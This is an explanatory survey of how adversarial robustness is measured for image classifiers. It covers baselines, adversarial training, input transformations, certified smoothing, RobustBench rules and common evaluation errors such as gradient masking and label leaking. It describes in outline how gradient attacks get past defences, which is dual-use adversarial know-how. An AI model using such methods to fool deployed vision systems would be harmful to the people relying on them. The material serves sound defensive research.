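John and Behmanush (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2 on four datasets of small images. They then attacked the models with FGSM, PGD and random noise over a wider range of budgets, with ε from 0.001 to 0.5. They had planned to include Inception-v3 but left it out because they ran short of computing power. The table shows ResNet-50's lowest and highest accuracy over all the budgets.

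| Dataset | Clean | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 40.3% to 51.2% | 23.0% to 48.2% | 23.2% to 49.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.2% | 12.3% to 24.1% | 7.7% to 24.0% | 6.5% to 22.4% |
| MNIST | 99.5% | 7.3% to 73.6% | 36.9% to 77.4% | 31.9% to 59.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.3% | 65.1% to 71.7% | 36.2% to 68.3% | 34.2% to 66.4% |

Something other than the attacks seems to have lowered these figures. Random noise at the smallest budget, about a quarter of a grey level, should change almost no predicted labels. Yet ResNet-50's best result on CIFAR-10 under noise is 41 points below its clean accuracy. A mismatch in how the images were prepared could explain this gap.

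A budget of 0.5 on the 0–1 scale lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey, which would leave about 10% accuracy on ten balanced classes. Yet PGD never reduced ResNet-50's accuracy below 23.2% on CIFAR-10 or 31.9% on MNIST, while random noise reduced it to 7.3% on MNIST. Either the budgets are on a different scale or the gradient attacks weren't working properly.

John and Behmanush recommend choosing a pre-trained model to suit the dataset, but their results are too unreliable to guide that choice. A range over all budgets also doesn't show how accuracy falls as ε grows.

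### Larger pre-trained encoders

An image encoder turns a picture into a list of features for other software to use. The widely used encoder DINOv2 was trained on over 140 million images, about a hundred times as many as ImageNet's training set contains.

DINOv2's extra training data did not make it robust. Çağatan and colleagues measured the ViT-B version's accuracy at 84.4% on clean images, 48.6% under PGD at ε = 0.25 and 0.7% at ε = 1. The older DINO transformer of the same size, trained only on ImageNet, was 6 points less accurate on clean images but more accurate under both attacks, at 57.9% and 8.4%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra data, because DINOv2's smaller versions, including ViT-B, were trained to imitate its largest one.

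*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports a more favourable result for detectors of AI-generated images built on DINOv2. White-box PGD never succeeded on more than 62% of images, which the paper credits to the stability of the encoder's features. But these detectors only decide whether an image is real or fake, whereas an attack on an ImageNet classifier can succeed by producing any of 999 wrong answers. The near-zero accuracy on ImageNet under perturbations of one grey level also makes it doubtful that the features are stable, and a better attack on the detectors might succeed more often.

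## How is the baseline used to measure a defence?

Researchers measure a defence by putting the defended and undefended models through the same attack and reporting both results. If a paper reported only that a defended ResNet-50 classifies 30% of images correctly under attack, the reader couldn't tell whether the defence worked, because the undefended network might have scored 0% or 28%.

### A fair comparison

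In this invented example, both networks are ResNet-50s facing the same attack at ε = 4.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76% | 0% |
| Defended | 66% | 30% |

The standard network's 0% accuracy under attack shows that the attack works. Competent attacks at this perturbation budget leave such networks with almost no accuracy, so a result of 60% would mean something was wrong with the attack. The defence raises robust accuracy by 30 points and lowers clean accuracy by 10 points.

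Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If an attacker alters a share q of the images, overall accuracy is 76(1 − q) for the standard network and 66(1 − q) + 30q for the defended one. The two are equal at q = 25%. Below that, the defended network makes more mistakes overall, but an operator may still prefer it if the mistakes an attacker chooses do more harm than ordinary ones.

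The defended and undefended networks should have the same architecture, or the measured difference between them will include effects unrelated to the defence. They also need the same test images, resolution and cropping, and the same perturbation budget in grey levels. Testing on more images reduces the margin of error, which for a robust accuracy of 30% is about 3 points with 1,000 images and 1.3 points with 5,000.

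The tester has to run the attack afresh on each network, with any defence included. Testing the defended network on adversarial examples made on the standard one only measures how well those examples transfer.

Both robust accuracies are upper limits that a better attack could lower. The standard network's accuracy is already near zero, so it can hardly fall further, but the defended network's might fall from 30% to 20%, which would reduce the measured gain by about a third. Most of the effort should therefore go into attacking the defended network.

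*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* uses this layout, with an ordinary Inception-v3 in the same table as the defended ImageNet models.

### PGD adversarial training

Adversarial training is the simplest defence to compare with a baseline, because it changes the weights and leaves the architecture alone. For ResNet-50, the comparison at ε = 4 looks like this:

| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 4 |
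|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | at most 0.3% |
| PGD adversarial training | about 62.6% | 27.6% |

These figures come from several tests. Çağatan and colleagues measured the 0.3% with PGD at ε = 1, and a larger budget can only help the attacker. The 27.6% is Croce and Hein's AutoAttack result for a ResNet-50 published in 2019. Its clean accuracy is approximated as 62.56%, the average for that year's robust ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

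Adversarial training thus raised accuracy on attacked images by about 27 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by about 13.5. By the formula above, the adversarially trained network is more accurate overall only if the attacker alters at least a third of the images.

A defence's gain over the baseline depends on the perturbation budget, while its loss of accuracy on clean images is the same at every budget. In Gavrikov and Keuper's test at ε = 0.5, adversarial training gained nearly 43 points over the original recipe. A defence can therefore look much better or worse depending on which budget its designers report.

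Adversarial training also takes more computation, which neither accuracy column measures. A three-step attack adds three forward and backward passes to every training pass, so training takes roughly four times as long.

Newer training recipes and larger networks do better. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four networks trained with three-step PGD at ε = 4 and tested on the same 1,000 images.

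| Adversarially trained network | Parameters | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The defended Swin-L, a transformer, is more accurate on clean images than an ordinary ResNet-50 and far more robust. To tell whether the defence reduced its clean accuracy, we would need to compare it with a standard Swin-L, which the table doesn't include.

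### Brain-inspired front ends

People aren't fooled by the tiny changes that fool a ResNet-50, so some researchers have copied parts of the visual system. VOneResNet50 replaces ResNet-50's first layers with a model of the primary visual cortex, where the cortex begins processing visual input. The model's filters respond to stripes of particular widths and angles, and it adds random noise like the variation in real neurons' responses. Researchers fitted the filters and noise to recordings from primates and did not train the network on adversarial examples.

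*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) compared a network with a defensive front end to a standard ResNet-50 and to a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at ε = 4. The first comparison shows whether the front end helps at all, and the second shows whether it helps as much as the usual defence.

The evaluation measured accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet validation images under a 64-step PGD attack with step size ε/8. The noise in VOneResNet50 makes the gradient slightly different each time, so the attack averaged eight gradients at every step. In checks that the attack worked, accuracy fell smoothly to 0% on every network as ε grew, more steps generally lowered accuracy further, and extra random starts or gradient samples made no significant difference.

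The team then examined the networks' internal responses at budgets of 0.25 and 1 grey level. Under attack, the responses to images of one class spread out and became harder to separate from those of other classes. VOneResNet50's front end slowed this spread compared with the standard ResNet-50, but adversarial training slowed it more. How separable the classes remained predicted accuracy well across the networks and budgets.

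VOneResNet50 also seems to work differently from the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network maps all slightly altered versions of a photograph to a small region, which stays small from layer to layer. In VOneResNet50 the region expands, much as it does in the standard network. But the noise already spreads out the responses to the unaltered photograph. For small changes, these overlap with the responses to the altered versions, and later layers have learned to handle that much variation.

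VOneResNet50's front end changes the architecture, so a standard ResNet-50 is no longer an exact match for it. An improvement could come from the filters, the noise or the combination. Dapello and colleagues therefore included a VOneResNet50 without noise and an otherwise standard ResNet-50 with a noisy layer in their wider analysis. They also trained a version with simple Gaussian noise instead of noise modelled on neurons. It was only marginally less robust, so the exact form of the biological noise doesn't seem to matter much.

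A matched control can change the result considerably. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) imitated the retina, which samples a scene densely at the point of fixation and sparsely elsewhere. Their network samples an image from five fixation points and averages the scores. An ordinary ResNet-18 differs from it in both the sampling and the averaging, so they added a control that averages an ordinary network's scores over five regions of the image.

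| Network | Clean ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 59.46% |
| Control: ordinary sampling, five regions | 61.28% |
| Retinal sampling, five fixations | 62.90% |

Retinal sampling appears to add 3.44 points over the standard network but adds only 1.62 over the control, so more than half of the apparent improvement comes from averaging five views. To measure robustness, Reddy and colleagues compared against the better of the two baselines at each setting. Across their attacks, the retinal network and a related design gained between roughly 0 and 30 points at perturbation budgets up to about 5 grey levels, mostly on subsets of ImageNet with 10 or 100 classes. There was no significant gain at larger budgets.

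### Cleaning the input

Another approach is to leave the classifier unchanged and try to remove the attack from the image first. Compression is a natural candidate because it discards fine detail that people don't notice. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) compared JPEG with two neural networks trained to compress images, ELIC and HiFiC, using each to compress images before a pre-trained ResNet-50 classified them.

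Räber and colleagues ran their main test on the validation images of Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, using a ten-step iterative attack. In one version, the attacker computes gradients through the classifier but not the compressor. The researchers call this "black-box", although the attacker knows all the classifier's weights. In the other version, the attacker computes gradients through both the classifier and the compressor.

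| Compressor | Clean | ε = 4, attacker ignores compressor | ε = 4, attacker includes compressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 6.5% | not applicable |
| JPEG | 99.6% | 99.2% | 29.0% |
| ELIC | 98.3% | 98.0% | 53.8% |
| HiFiC | 97.5% | 97.1% | 37.9% |

An attack that ignores the compressor makes a defence look stronger than it is, because it targets the undefended network and the compressor then cleans up the adversarial images. This is the same mistake as reusing the baseline's adversarial examples. Under such an attack, all three defences appear to solve the problem with almost no downside. Including ELIC in the attack cuts ELIC's gain from about 92 points to 47.

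The 47-point gain came with a loss of just 1.5 points of clean accuracy, but the attack took only ten steps, and ELIC's accuracy dropped to 29.3% at ε = 8. Imagenette is also unusually easy to classify because it has only ten classes. When Räber and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 images from all of ImageNet, compression reduced clean accuracy more, and it affected ResNet-50 more than the transformer ViT-B/16. Compression also slows classification, from 5 milliseconds per image without a defence to 8 with JPEG and 14 with either learned compressor.

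The undefended row is particularly useful for judging the other attacks in this study. FGSM at ε = 4 left the undefended ResNet-50 with 92.2% accuracy, so it is a weak test of any defence. Accuracy was lower, at 86.8%, when ELIC was added as a defence and included in the attack. Someone who tried only FGSM could conclude that the compressor makes the network more vulnerable.

The Carlini–Wagner results have the same problem. The attack left the undefended network with 94.4% accuracy, even though it allowed changes with an L2 norm of up to 4. On the usual 0–1 pixel scale, that limit is nearly 40 times the median change DeepFool needed to fool a ResNet-50 in Brendel and colleagues' test. Räber and colleagues ran only 50 steps and didn't search for the best value of the constant c. HiFiC's 97.2% under the same attack is therefore very weak evidence of its robustness.

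They also tried compressing each image several times. On Imagenette, five rounds of JPEG raised accuracy above 90% at ε = 8, even when the attack included all five. This could be a real gain in robustness, or the gradient may become less useful to the attack after passing through five approximations of JPEG. The study used only gradient-based attacks, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

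### Certified smoothing

The measured robustness of the three defences above depends on how well they were attacked. Certified smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019, gives a mathematical guarantee instead.

The method builds a new classifier from an existing one, such as a pre-trained ResNet-50. To classify an image, it adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the network gives that answer with probability p, and p is above one half. Then no change to the image with an L2 norm below

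R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The formula, including the bell-curve function Φ⁻¹, is the one Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to a flat boundary. For the smoothed classifier it is a guarantee because a flat boundary is the worst case, and any other shape leaves the attacker at least as far to go.

With σ = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale (about 64 grey levels) and p = 99%, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. The median DeepFool change that fooled a standard ResNet-50 had an L2 norm of about 0.11, so the undefended network would fail on more than half of the images at this radius.

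Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on sampling. If the network gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies of an image, then p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.62. If it gives the same answer for 100,000 copies, the radius is 0.95. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and a larger radius requires far more computation for every image.

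A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, but that answer may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right and for which R is at least some chosen radius.

An ordinary ResNet-50 is a poor starting point because standard networks make many mistakes in heavy noise, as Ford and colleagues found with Inception-v3. If the network doesn't predict any single class more than half the time, this formula provides no certificate. One remedy is to retrain the network on noisy images. Another is to put a denoiser in front of it and leave its weights unchanged. The proof still holds if the method adds the noise before the denoiser, because the proof treats the denoiser and the network as one classifier.

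An attack gives an upper limit on the standard network's robust accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower limit on the smoothed classifier's. If the standard network scores 5% under an L2 attack and the smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 40% at the same radius (invented figures), the true gain is at least 35 points, apart from sampling error. A comparison based on attacks alone cannot establish a minimum gain. The true gain may be much larger, because certificates often underestimate robustness significantly, according to *RobustBench*.

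The guarantee above is for L2, and it becomes much weaker when converted to L∞. A uniform change of 4 grey levels has an L2 norm of 6.1 on ResNet-50's input, so a radius of 0.58 covers uniform changes of only 0.38 of a grey level. With p at 99%, covering ε = 4 would take a σ of 2.6, more than twice the full range from black to white, so the network's input would be almost entirely noise.

### RobustBench's rules

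RobustBench runs the same test on every model and limits which models it accepts, to guard against weak testing by a defence's own designers. According to *RobustBench*, a classifier must have gradients that are generally non-zero, produce its output without randomness, and classify images without running an optimisation loop.

These rules suit adversarial training but exclude many of the other defences in this section, so a missing entry doesn't mean that a defence failed. VOneResNet50 and certified smoothing use random noise, and JPEG compression rounds its values, which makes the true gradient zero almost everywhere. The project excludes defences like these because they often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust, and because no standard attack tests them all reliably. It acknowledges defences with provable guarantees as an exception to this criticism.

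The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on accepted models, with ε = 4 on ImageNet and ε = 8 on CIFAR-10. Their example command for ImageNet uses 5,000 images. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a model, the leaderboard also reports the lower result.

The last row of the CIFAR-10 table in the project's documentation is a standard model with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. The model just above it has 84.36% clean accuracy and 41.44% robust accuracy. The corresponding row for ImageNet is a standard ResNet-50, whose robust accuracy is also close to zero.

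In Bunzel's 2026 tables, the ImageNet model with the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack is an adversarially trained Swin-L with MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features after training. It reaches 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy, but the robust figure may be too high. On CIFAR-10, an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced the robust accuracy of one MeanSparse model from 72.08% to 68.94%. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, so a similar loss on ImageNet would put the Swin-L below 60%, and it might no longer rank first.

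The leaderboard also doesn't include every published result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports that a very large transformer trained on DataComp-1B beat the previous ImageNet record for L∞ robustness by 11.4 points under AutoAttack. If that record was the 59.56% on the leaderboard at about that time, the new model reached about 71%, well above anything in Bunzel's tables.

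The standard model's row can also reveal drawbacks of a defence other than lower clean accuracy. In *RobustBench*, the standard model correctly classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images with heavy fog, while three adversarially trained models correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an exception, since adversarial training helps on average across the types of image corruption in that test.

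### VanillaBench and the cost in clean accuracy

Papers on defences usually compare a new robust model with earlier robust models, so they don't show what the model loses compared with one trained in the ordinary way (a "vanilla" model). Bunzel set out to measure this loss for all 186 robust models then listed on RobustBench.

For the 30 ImageNet models, the average comparison with the same architectures is:

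| | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust models | 73.12% | 46.69% |
| Same architectures, ordinary training | 81.64% | not measured |

On clean images, robust models are on average 8.52 points less accurate than their standard counterparts, with individual models ranging from 20.51 points below to 0.39 points above. If standard networks score about 0% at ε = 4, the average robust model is more accurate overall once an attacker alters more than about 15% of the images. For the 2019 ResNet-50, that threshold is a third.

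Only one model had higher clean accuracy than its counterpart, and it is weak evidence that a model can gain robustness without losing clean accuracy. If its clean accuracy was measured on 5,000 images, as in RobustBench's example command, the margin of error is about 1.2 points, three times its lead.

The average accuracy gap is 8.52 points against the matched baseline, but 17.88 points against the best ImageNet classifier of any architecture, which reaches 91.0%. The larger gap tells a buyer how much accuracy they give up by choosing a robust model. The matched figure is better for judging the defence, because the larger one also includes the effects of differences in architecture and training data.

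Even the matched figure depends on the checkpoint. Bunzel took the standard accuracies from published sources, using figures for torchvision's V1 weights or those in the original architecture papers, and acknowledges that the evaluation methods and training recipes may differ. For ResNet-50, choosing the more accurate V2 weights would raise the 2019 model's apparent loss of accuracy from about 13.5 points to 18. Neither set of weights is an exact match, because the robust networks had their own training schedules and image augmentation. The ideal baseline would use the robust model's whole training recipe without the adversarial examples.

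Robust ImageNet models have also become more accurate on clean images.

| Year of publication | Average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 62.56% |
| 2020 | 60.25% |
| 2022 | 72.64% |
| 2023 | 75.88% |
| 2024 | 77.35% |

Part of this rise must come from better architectures, because the early robust models were mostly ResNets and the recent ones include ConvNeXts and large transformers. A yearly average of the matched gap would show how much adversarial training itself has improved, but Bunzel's tables give that gap only for all years combined.

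### Do robust models see categories as people do?

A robust model gives the same answer when an image changes slightly, as a person does. Reznik and colleagues tested whether such models also classify other unusual images as people do, using the four adversarially trained networks listed earlier, from ResNet-101 to Swin-L.

Researchers used an image generator to produce pictures on which two of the networks disagreed. For example, one network might be confident that a picture showed a lion while the other was confident that it showed a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' labels. Ten people judged each picture.

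| Classifier being tested | Agreement with people's choices | How well other people's majority predicted the same choices |
|---|---|---|
| Four networks, each on pictures designed to split it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| 17 other robust models, on all the pictures | 60.7% to 73.2% | 85.9% |

The four networks did no better than chance, even on pictures where all ten people agreed. The method selects for disagreement, since at least one network in each pair has to differ from any given person. But it didn't force every network down to 50%. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%.

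The 17 other models were not used to make the pictures, so their results are a fairer guide to ordinary disagreement between models and people. On average, they matched an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not match people's choices detectably more often.

This is consistent with the robust accuracies, because adversarial training only trains a network to keep its answer the same within a small distance of the training photographs, and the generated pictures can be far from any photograph.

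However, the study reports no results for undefended models. It shows that robust models fall well short of human agreement, but a standard ResNet-50 might have done worse, better or the same on these pictures. In earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, cited by Reznik and colleagues, people tended to side with the adversarially trained network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Running standard versions of the same four architectures on the 1,008 pictures would show whether the same pattern holds on ImageNet.

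## When does a comparison with the baseline mislead?

Kurakin and colleagues compared a standard Inception-v3 network with an adversarially trained one. On the same images and with the same perturbation budget, the adversarially trained network beat the baseline by 44 points under one attack and by less than one point under another.

### A gain against one attack only

They trained the defended network on batches of 32 images. In each batch, they replaced 16 images with new adversarial examples made with the one-step least-likely-class attack. They picked ε at random for each image, up to 16, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only to that ε. The defence lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. The table gives accuracy on the validation images at ε = 16.

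| Attack | Standard | Adversarially trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% | 44.4 points |
| Iterative least-likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.8 points |
| Basic iterative | 25.9% | 23.2% | −2.7 points |

A comparison with the baseline misleads when it uses only the one-step attack, under which the defence appears to nearly solve the problem. Under the iterative least-likely-class attack, the defence prevents about 400 misclassifications among the 50,000 images. The gain under that attack was larger at ε = 2, but still only 5.8 points.

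The 44-point gain can mislead because the defended network had trained on the attack used to measure it, even though both networks had the same architecture and faced the same images and budget. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the training attack, because the network may have learned to mask its gradients from that attack. Unlike an iterative attack, a one-step attack can't recover from a misleading first gradient.

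Two of the one-step results are reasons for caution about the comparison. The attack left the undefended network with 29.5% accuracy, far from zero. The defended network's accuracy rose from 73.5% at ε = 2 to 74.5% at ε = 8, so the attack must have used the larger budget less effectively.

Larger networks made the defence look even better. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled the number of filters in each layer, the adversarially trained network was almost as accurate under one-step attacks as on clean images. None of their networks was nearly that accurate under iterative attacks. They also tried training on iterative adversarial examples, but saw no benefit and suggested that much larger models might be necessary. Later teams got PGD adversarial training to work on ResNet-50.

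### Label leaking

Inception-v3 showed an even larger false gain when it was trained on FGSM images and tested with FGSM. It classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 87.0% of attacked images at ε = 16. No competent attack can raise accuracy, because the attacker can submit the original image unchanged. The network's true robust accuracy was therefore at most 76.6%, and probably far lower.

The cause was label leaking, in which a network infers the true label from the attacker's change. In the four-input cat-and-dog classifier, FGSM changes every cat by (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1) and every dog by the opposite. A network that trains on such images can learn to recognise the two patterns and read the label from them, even for a cat it would otherwise misclassify. In a deep network the change varies from image to image, but it apparently remains predictable enough to reveal the label.

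Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network is right when the attack uses the true label and wrong when it doesn't. They went back to an adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014 and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed, because the attack caused many more errors than the leak prevented.

A label leak can't show up in the undefended row, because a standard network has never trained on FGSM images. After 90,000 training steps, accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16 was 36.7% for the standard network and 83.2% for the FGSM-trained one, an apparent gain of 46.5 points. The team recommends attacks that don't use the true label, for example by replacing it with the network's own prediction. That removes the leak but doesn't make a one-step attack strong. The 73.9% in the table came from an attack that never used the true label.

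### Transforming the image first

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tried to protect ResNet-50 by altering each image before the network classified it. They tested five transformations:

- averaging the network's answers over 30 small random crops, each enlarged to full size
- reducing each colour value to 3 bits, or eight possible levels
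- JPEG compression
- total variance minimisation, which drops random pixels and rebuilds the smoothest image that fits the rest
- quilting, which rebuilds the image from 5×5 patches out of a store of one million patches from clean photographs

An attack's size here is the L2 norm of the change divided by the L2 norm of the image. Without a transformation, three of the four attacks fooled ResNet-50 on nearly every image, and FGSM fooled it on 80% to 90%. The table shows how quilting did in three tests, the last two with an average attack size of 0.06.

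| Network the attacker used for gradients | Network that classified the quilted images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | The same network | 30% to 40% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 retrained on quilted images | 64% to 66% |
| Retrained ResNet-50, without quilting | The same retrained network | 31% to 40% |

In all three tests, the attacker computed gradients as if the quilting didn't exist, an assumption Guo and colleagues stated openly. Against such an attacker, the middle row looks like a near-complete defence, since the retrained network scored only 70% on clean images. Guo and colleagues expected quilting and total variance minimisation to be hard to get around even for an attacker who knew about them, because both involve random choices and neither has a usable gradient.

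Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked through the transformations using two techniques. One of them handles steps that have no useful gradient. The attacker runs the real transformation on the forward pass, but computes the gradient on the backward pass as if the output equalled the input.

Reduction to 3 bits shows why this works. The eight levels are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. Pixel values of 0.45 and 0.46 both round to 3/7, so the measured slope is zero. But 0.55 rounds to 4/7. Over longer distances the output rises about as fast as the input, so a slope of 1 is a good guess. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps.

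The second technique deals with randomness by averaging the gradients over many random draws, as the attack on VOneResNet50 did.

Athalye and colleagues first confirmed that the transformations protected an Inception-v3 about as well as had been reported for ResNet-50. They then attacked 1,000 random images, each with a random target class. Even with the strongest transformation, accuracy fell to 0% and the attack produced the target class every time. The relative change to the images was 0.01, a sixth of that in the quilting table.

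Most of the differences between the two studies made the later attack harder. It had a smaller budget and had to reach a chosen class. The change of network is unlikely to explain the collapse, because the transformations had seemed to protect Inception-v3 as well. The likely reason is therefore the attacker's knowledge of the transformation.

The undefended row didn't reveal the problem. Its accuracy was close to zero, as expected, which showed that the attacks worked on an ordinary ResNet-50 but not whether they worked on a network with quilting in front.

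### The same failure in other defences

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a 2018 conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that the defence's design makes unavoidable. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and one partly.

One of the six defenses randomly resizes and pads each image before an Inception-v3 classifies it. The designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy on images that the network had first classified correctly. That attack covered only a small, fixed set of random patterns, and the designers had called covering more of them computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.0% at ε = 8 by sampling the random patterns throughout the attack. They counted an attack on an image as successful only if the network misclassified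 the image all ten times they tested it.

A defence that builds on an existing one should be compared with that one, because a comparison with an undefended network can hide a loss of robustness. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, but a better attack reduced this to 30%. An undefended network scores about 0%, so the combination still appears to gain 30 points. But adversarial training alone reached about 50% in the same study, so adding the encoding made the network about 20 points worse.

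*REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020) lists four other, earlier ImageNet defences with claimed accuracies between 75% and 86% that all later fell to 0%. A fifth fell from 27.9% to 0.1%.

### Smaller faults in the numbers

A comparison can mislead even when the attack works properly on both networks. Suppose a tester copies a near-zero baseline at ε = 2 from an earlier paper, but applies ε = 2 after normalisation when testing a "defended" ResNet-50. The real limit is then only about 0.45 of a grey level. Gavrikov and Keuper measured 18.4% accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50 at ε = 0.5, so a defence that did nothing would seem to add about 18 points of accuracy.

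Athalye and colleagues give two figures for the budget of their attack on the transformations, a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in the text and 0.005 in a table. The larger figure is probably a mistake. If a typical photograph has a root-mean-square pixel value of about 0.5, a relative change of 0.01 comes to 0.005, or 1.3 grey levels, which matches the table.

The choice of checkpoint can also create a false gain. At ε = 0.5, torchvision's V2 weights for ResNet-50 scored 21.5 points higher than the weights from the original recipe. If a designer builds a defence on V2 but takes the baseline from an older paper, the comparison wrongly attributes those points to the defence.

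Image size has an even larger effect. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs at three sizes. At ε = 1, AutoAttack succeeded on 27.7% of images at 32×32 pixels, 69.9% at 64×64 and 98.0% at 128×128. A defence tested at 32×32 would therefore start with an advantage of about 70 percentage points over a baseline tested at 128×128.

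Counting only the images that each network classified correctly before the attack can reverse the networks' ranking. This invented example compares two defended networks under the same attack.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of first-correct images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 42.0% | 70% |
| B | 76% | 45.6% | 60% |

Network B classifies more images correctly than network A, both with and without an attack, but A has the higher survival rate because it classified fewer images correctly to begin with. Survival rates also make a defense look better than accuracy under attack does. Guo and colleagues write that quilting with retraining defends against 80% to 90% of attacks, but the retrained ResNet-50's accuracy under attack was about 65%.

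Targeted success rates can leave out most of the errors an attack causes. Suppose a defended network classifies 700 of 1,000 images correctly, and a targeted attack moves 140 of these into the chosen class and 350 into other wrong classes. The defence "resists" 80% of the targeted attacks, but only 210 images are still classified correctly, so robust accuracy is 21%. Comparing the 80% with a baseline's 0% accuracy under an untargeted attack would be meaningless.

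For this reason, Athalye and colleagues consider targeted attacks harder to carry out and untargeted attacks harder to defend against. But a targeted attack can be a good way to find untargeted errors if the attacker tries several target classes and accepts any wrong answer. On CIFAR and ImageNet models, Croce and Hein compared five untargeted runs of their APGD-DLR attack with a targeted version that tried nine classes in turn. The targeted version reduced accuracy further in 35 of 36 cases, by up to 12.5 points.

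A weak attack can make a defence appear to improve robustness when it doesn't. Suppose an adversarial example exists for each of 100 images on both networks. A poor search finds 60 of them on the standard network but only 35 on the defended one, because the defence has made the gradients less useful. Measured accuracy is then 40% for the standard network and 65% for the defended one, but true robust accuracy is zero for both. The standard network's 40% accuracy is a sign that the attack is too weak.

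### Checks on the attack

Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist based on failures like these. The table lists the main checks on the attack itself and shows which of them the undefended network helps with.

| Check | Use of the undefended network |
|---|---|
| Attack the complete defence, with an attacker who knows how it works | None |
| Confirm that iterative attacks beat one-step attacks | None |
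| Raise ε until accuracy falls to the level of guessing | None |
| Double the number of steps and confirm that the success rate doesn't rise | None |
| Confirm that gradient attacks beat random noise and attacks without gradients | None |
| If the defence is random, fix the randomness and confirm that the attack succeeds | None |
| Confirm that white-box attacks beat transfer from a similar model | Source of the transferred images |
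| If part of the defence has no gradient, add that part to an undefended model and confirm that the attack succeeds | The model under attack |
| Remove the defence but keep any other changes to the model, and confirm that the attack succeeds | The model under attack |
| Try any new attack on a model known to be weak | A natural choice of weak model |

Most of these checks concern the defended network alone. The undefended network is mainly useful for checking that the attack code works and that side effects of the defence aren't blocking it. It is also a good source of adversarial images for transfer attacks, because ordinary attacks reliably make it misclassify images with high confidence. If those images fool the defended network more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is faulty.

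The quilting tests fail the first check because Guo and colleagues keep the transformation secret from the attacker. Carlini and colleagues see no reason to study an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, except as a bare minimum. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its whole design is public. A defence may still draw fresh random numbers for each image, as long as the attacker knows how it draws them. Guo and colleagues themselves cite the principle against other defences.

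An attack that meets the first check is called an adaptive attack, and it takes work. The team that broke the 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them, which is one reason the checklist asks designers to publish their code and weights. Passing every check is still weak evidence that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass them all, and that some of the strongest known defences fail at least one.

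### Is AutoAttack the right common test?

The checklist leaves a lot to the tester's judgement, and Croce and Hein found that even papers that try to follow it can overstate robustness. With its fixed settings, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 defended models without randomness. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For one MNIST defence, robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

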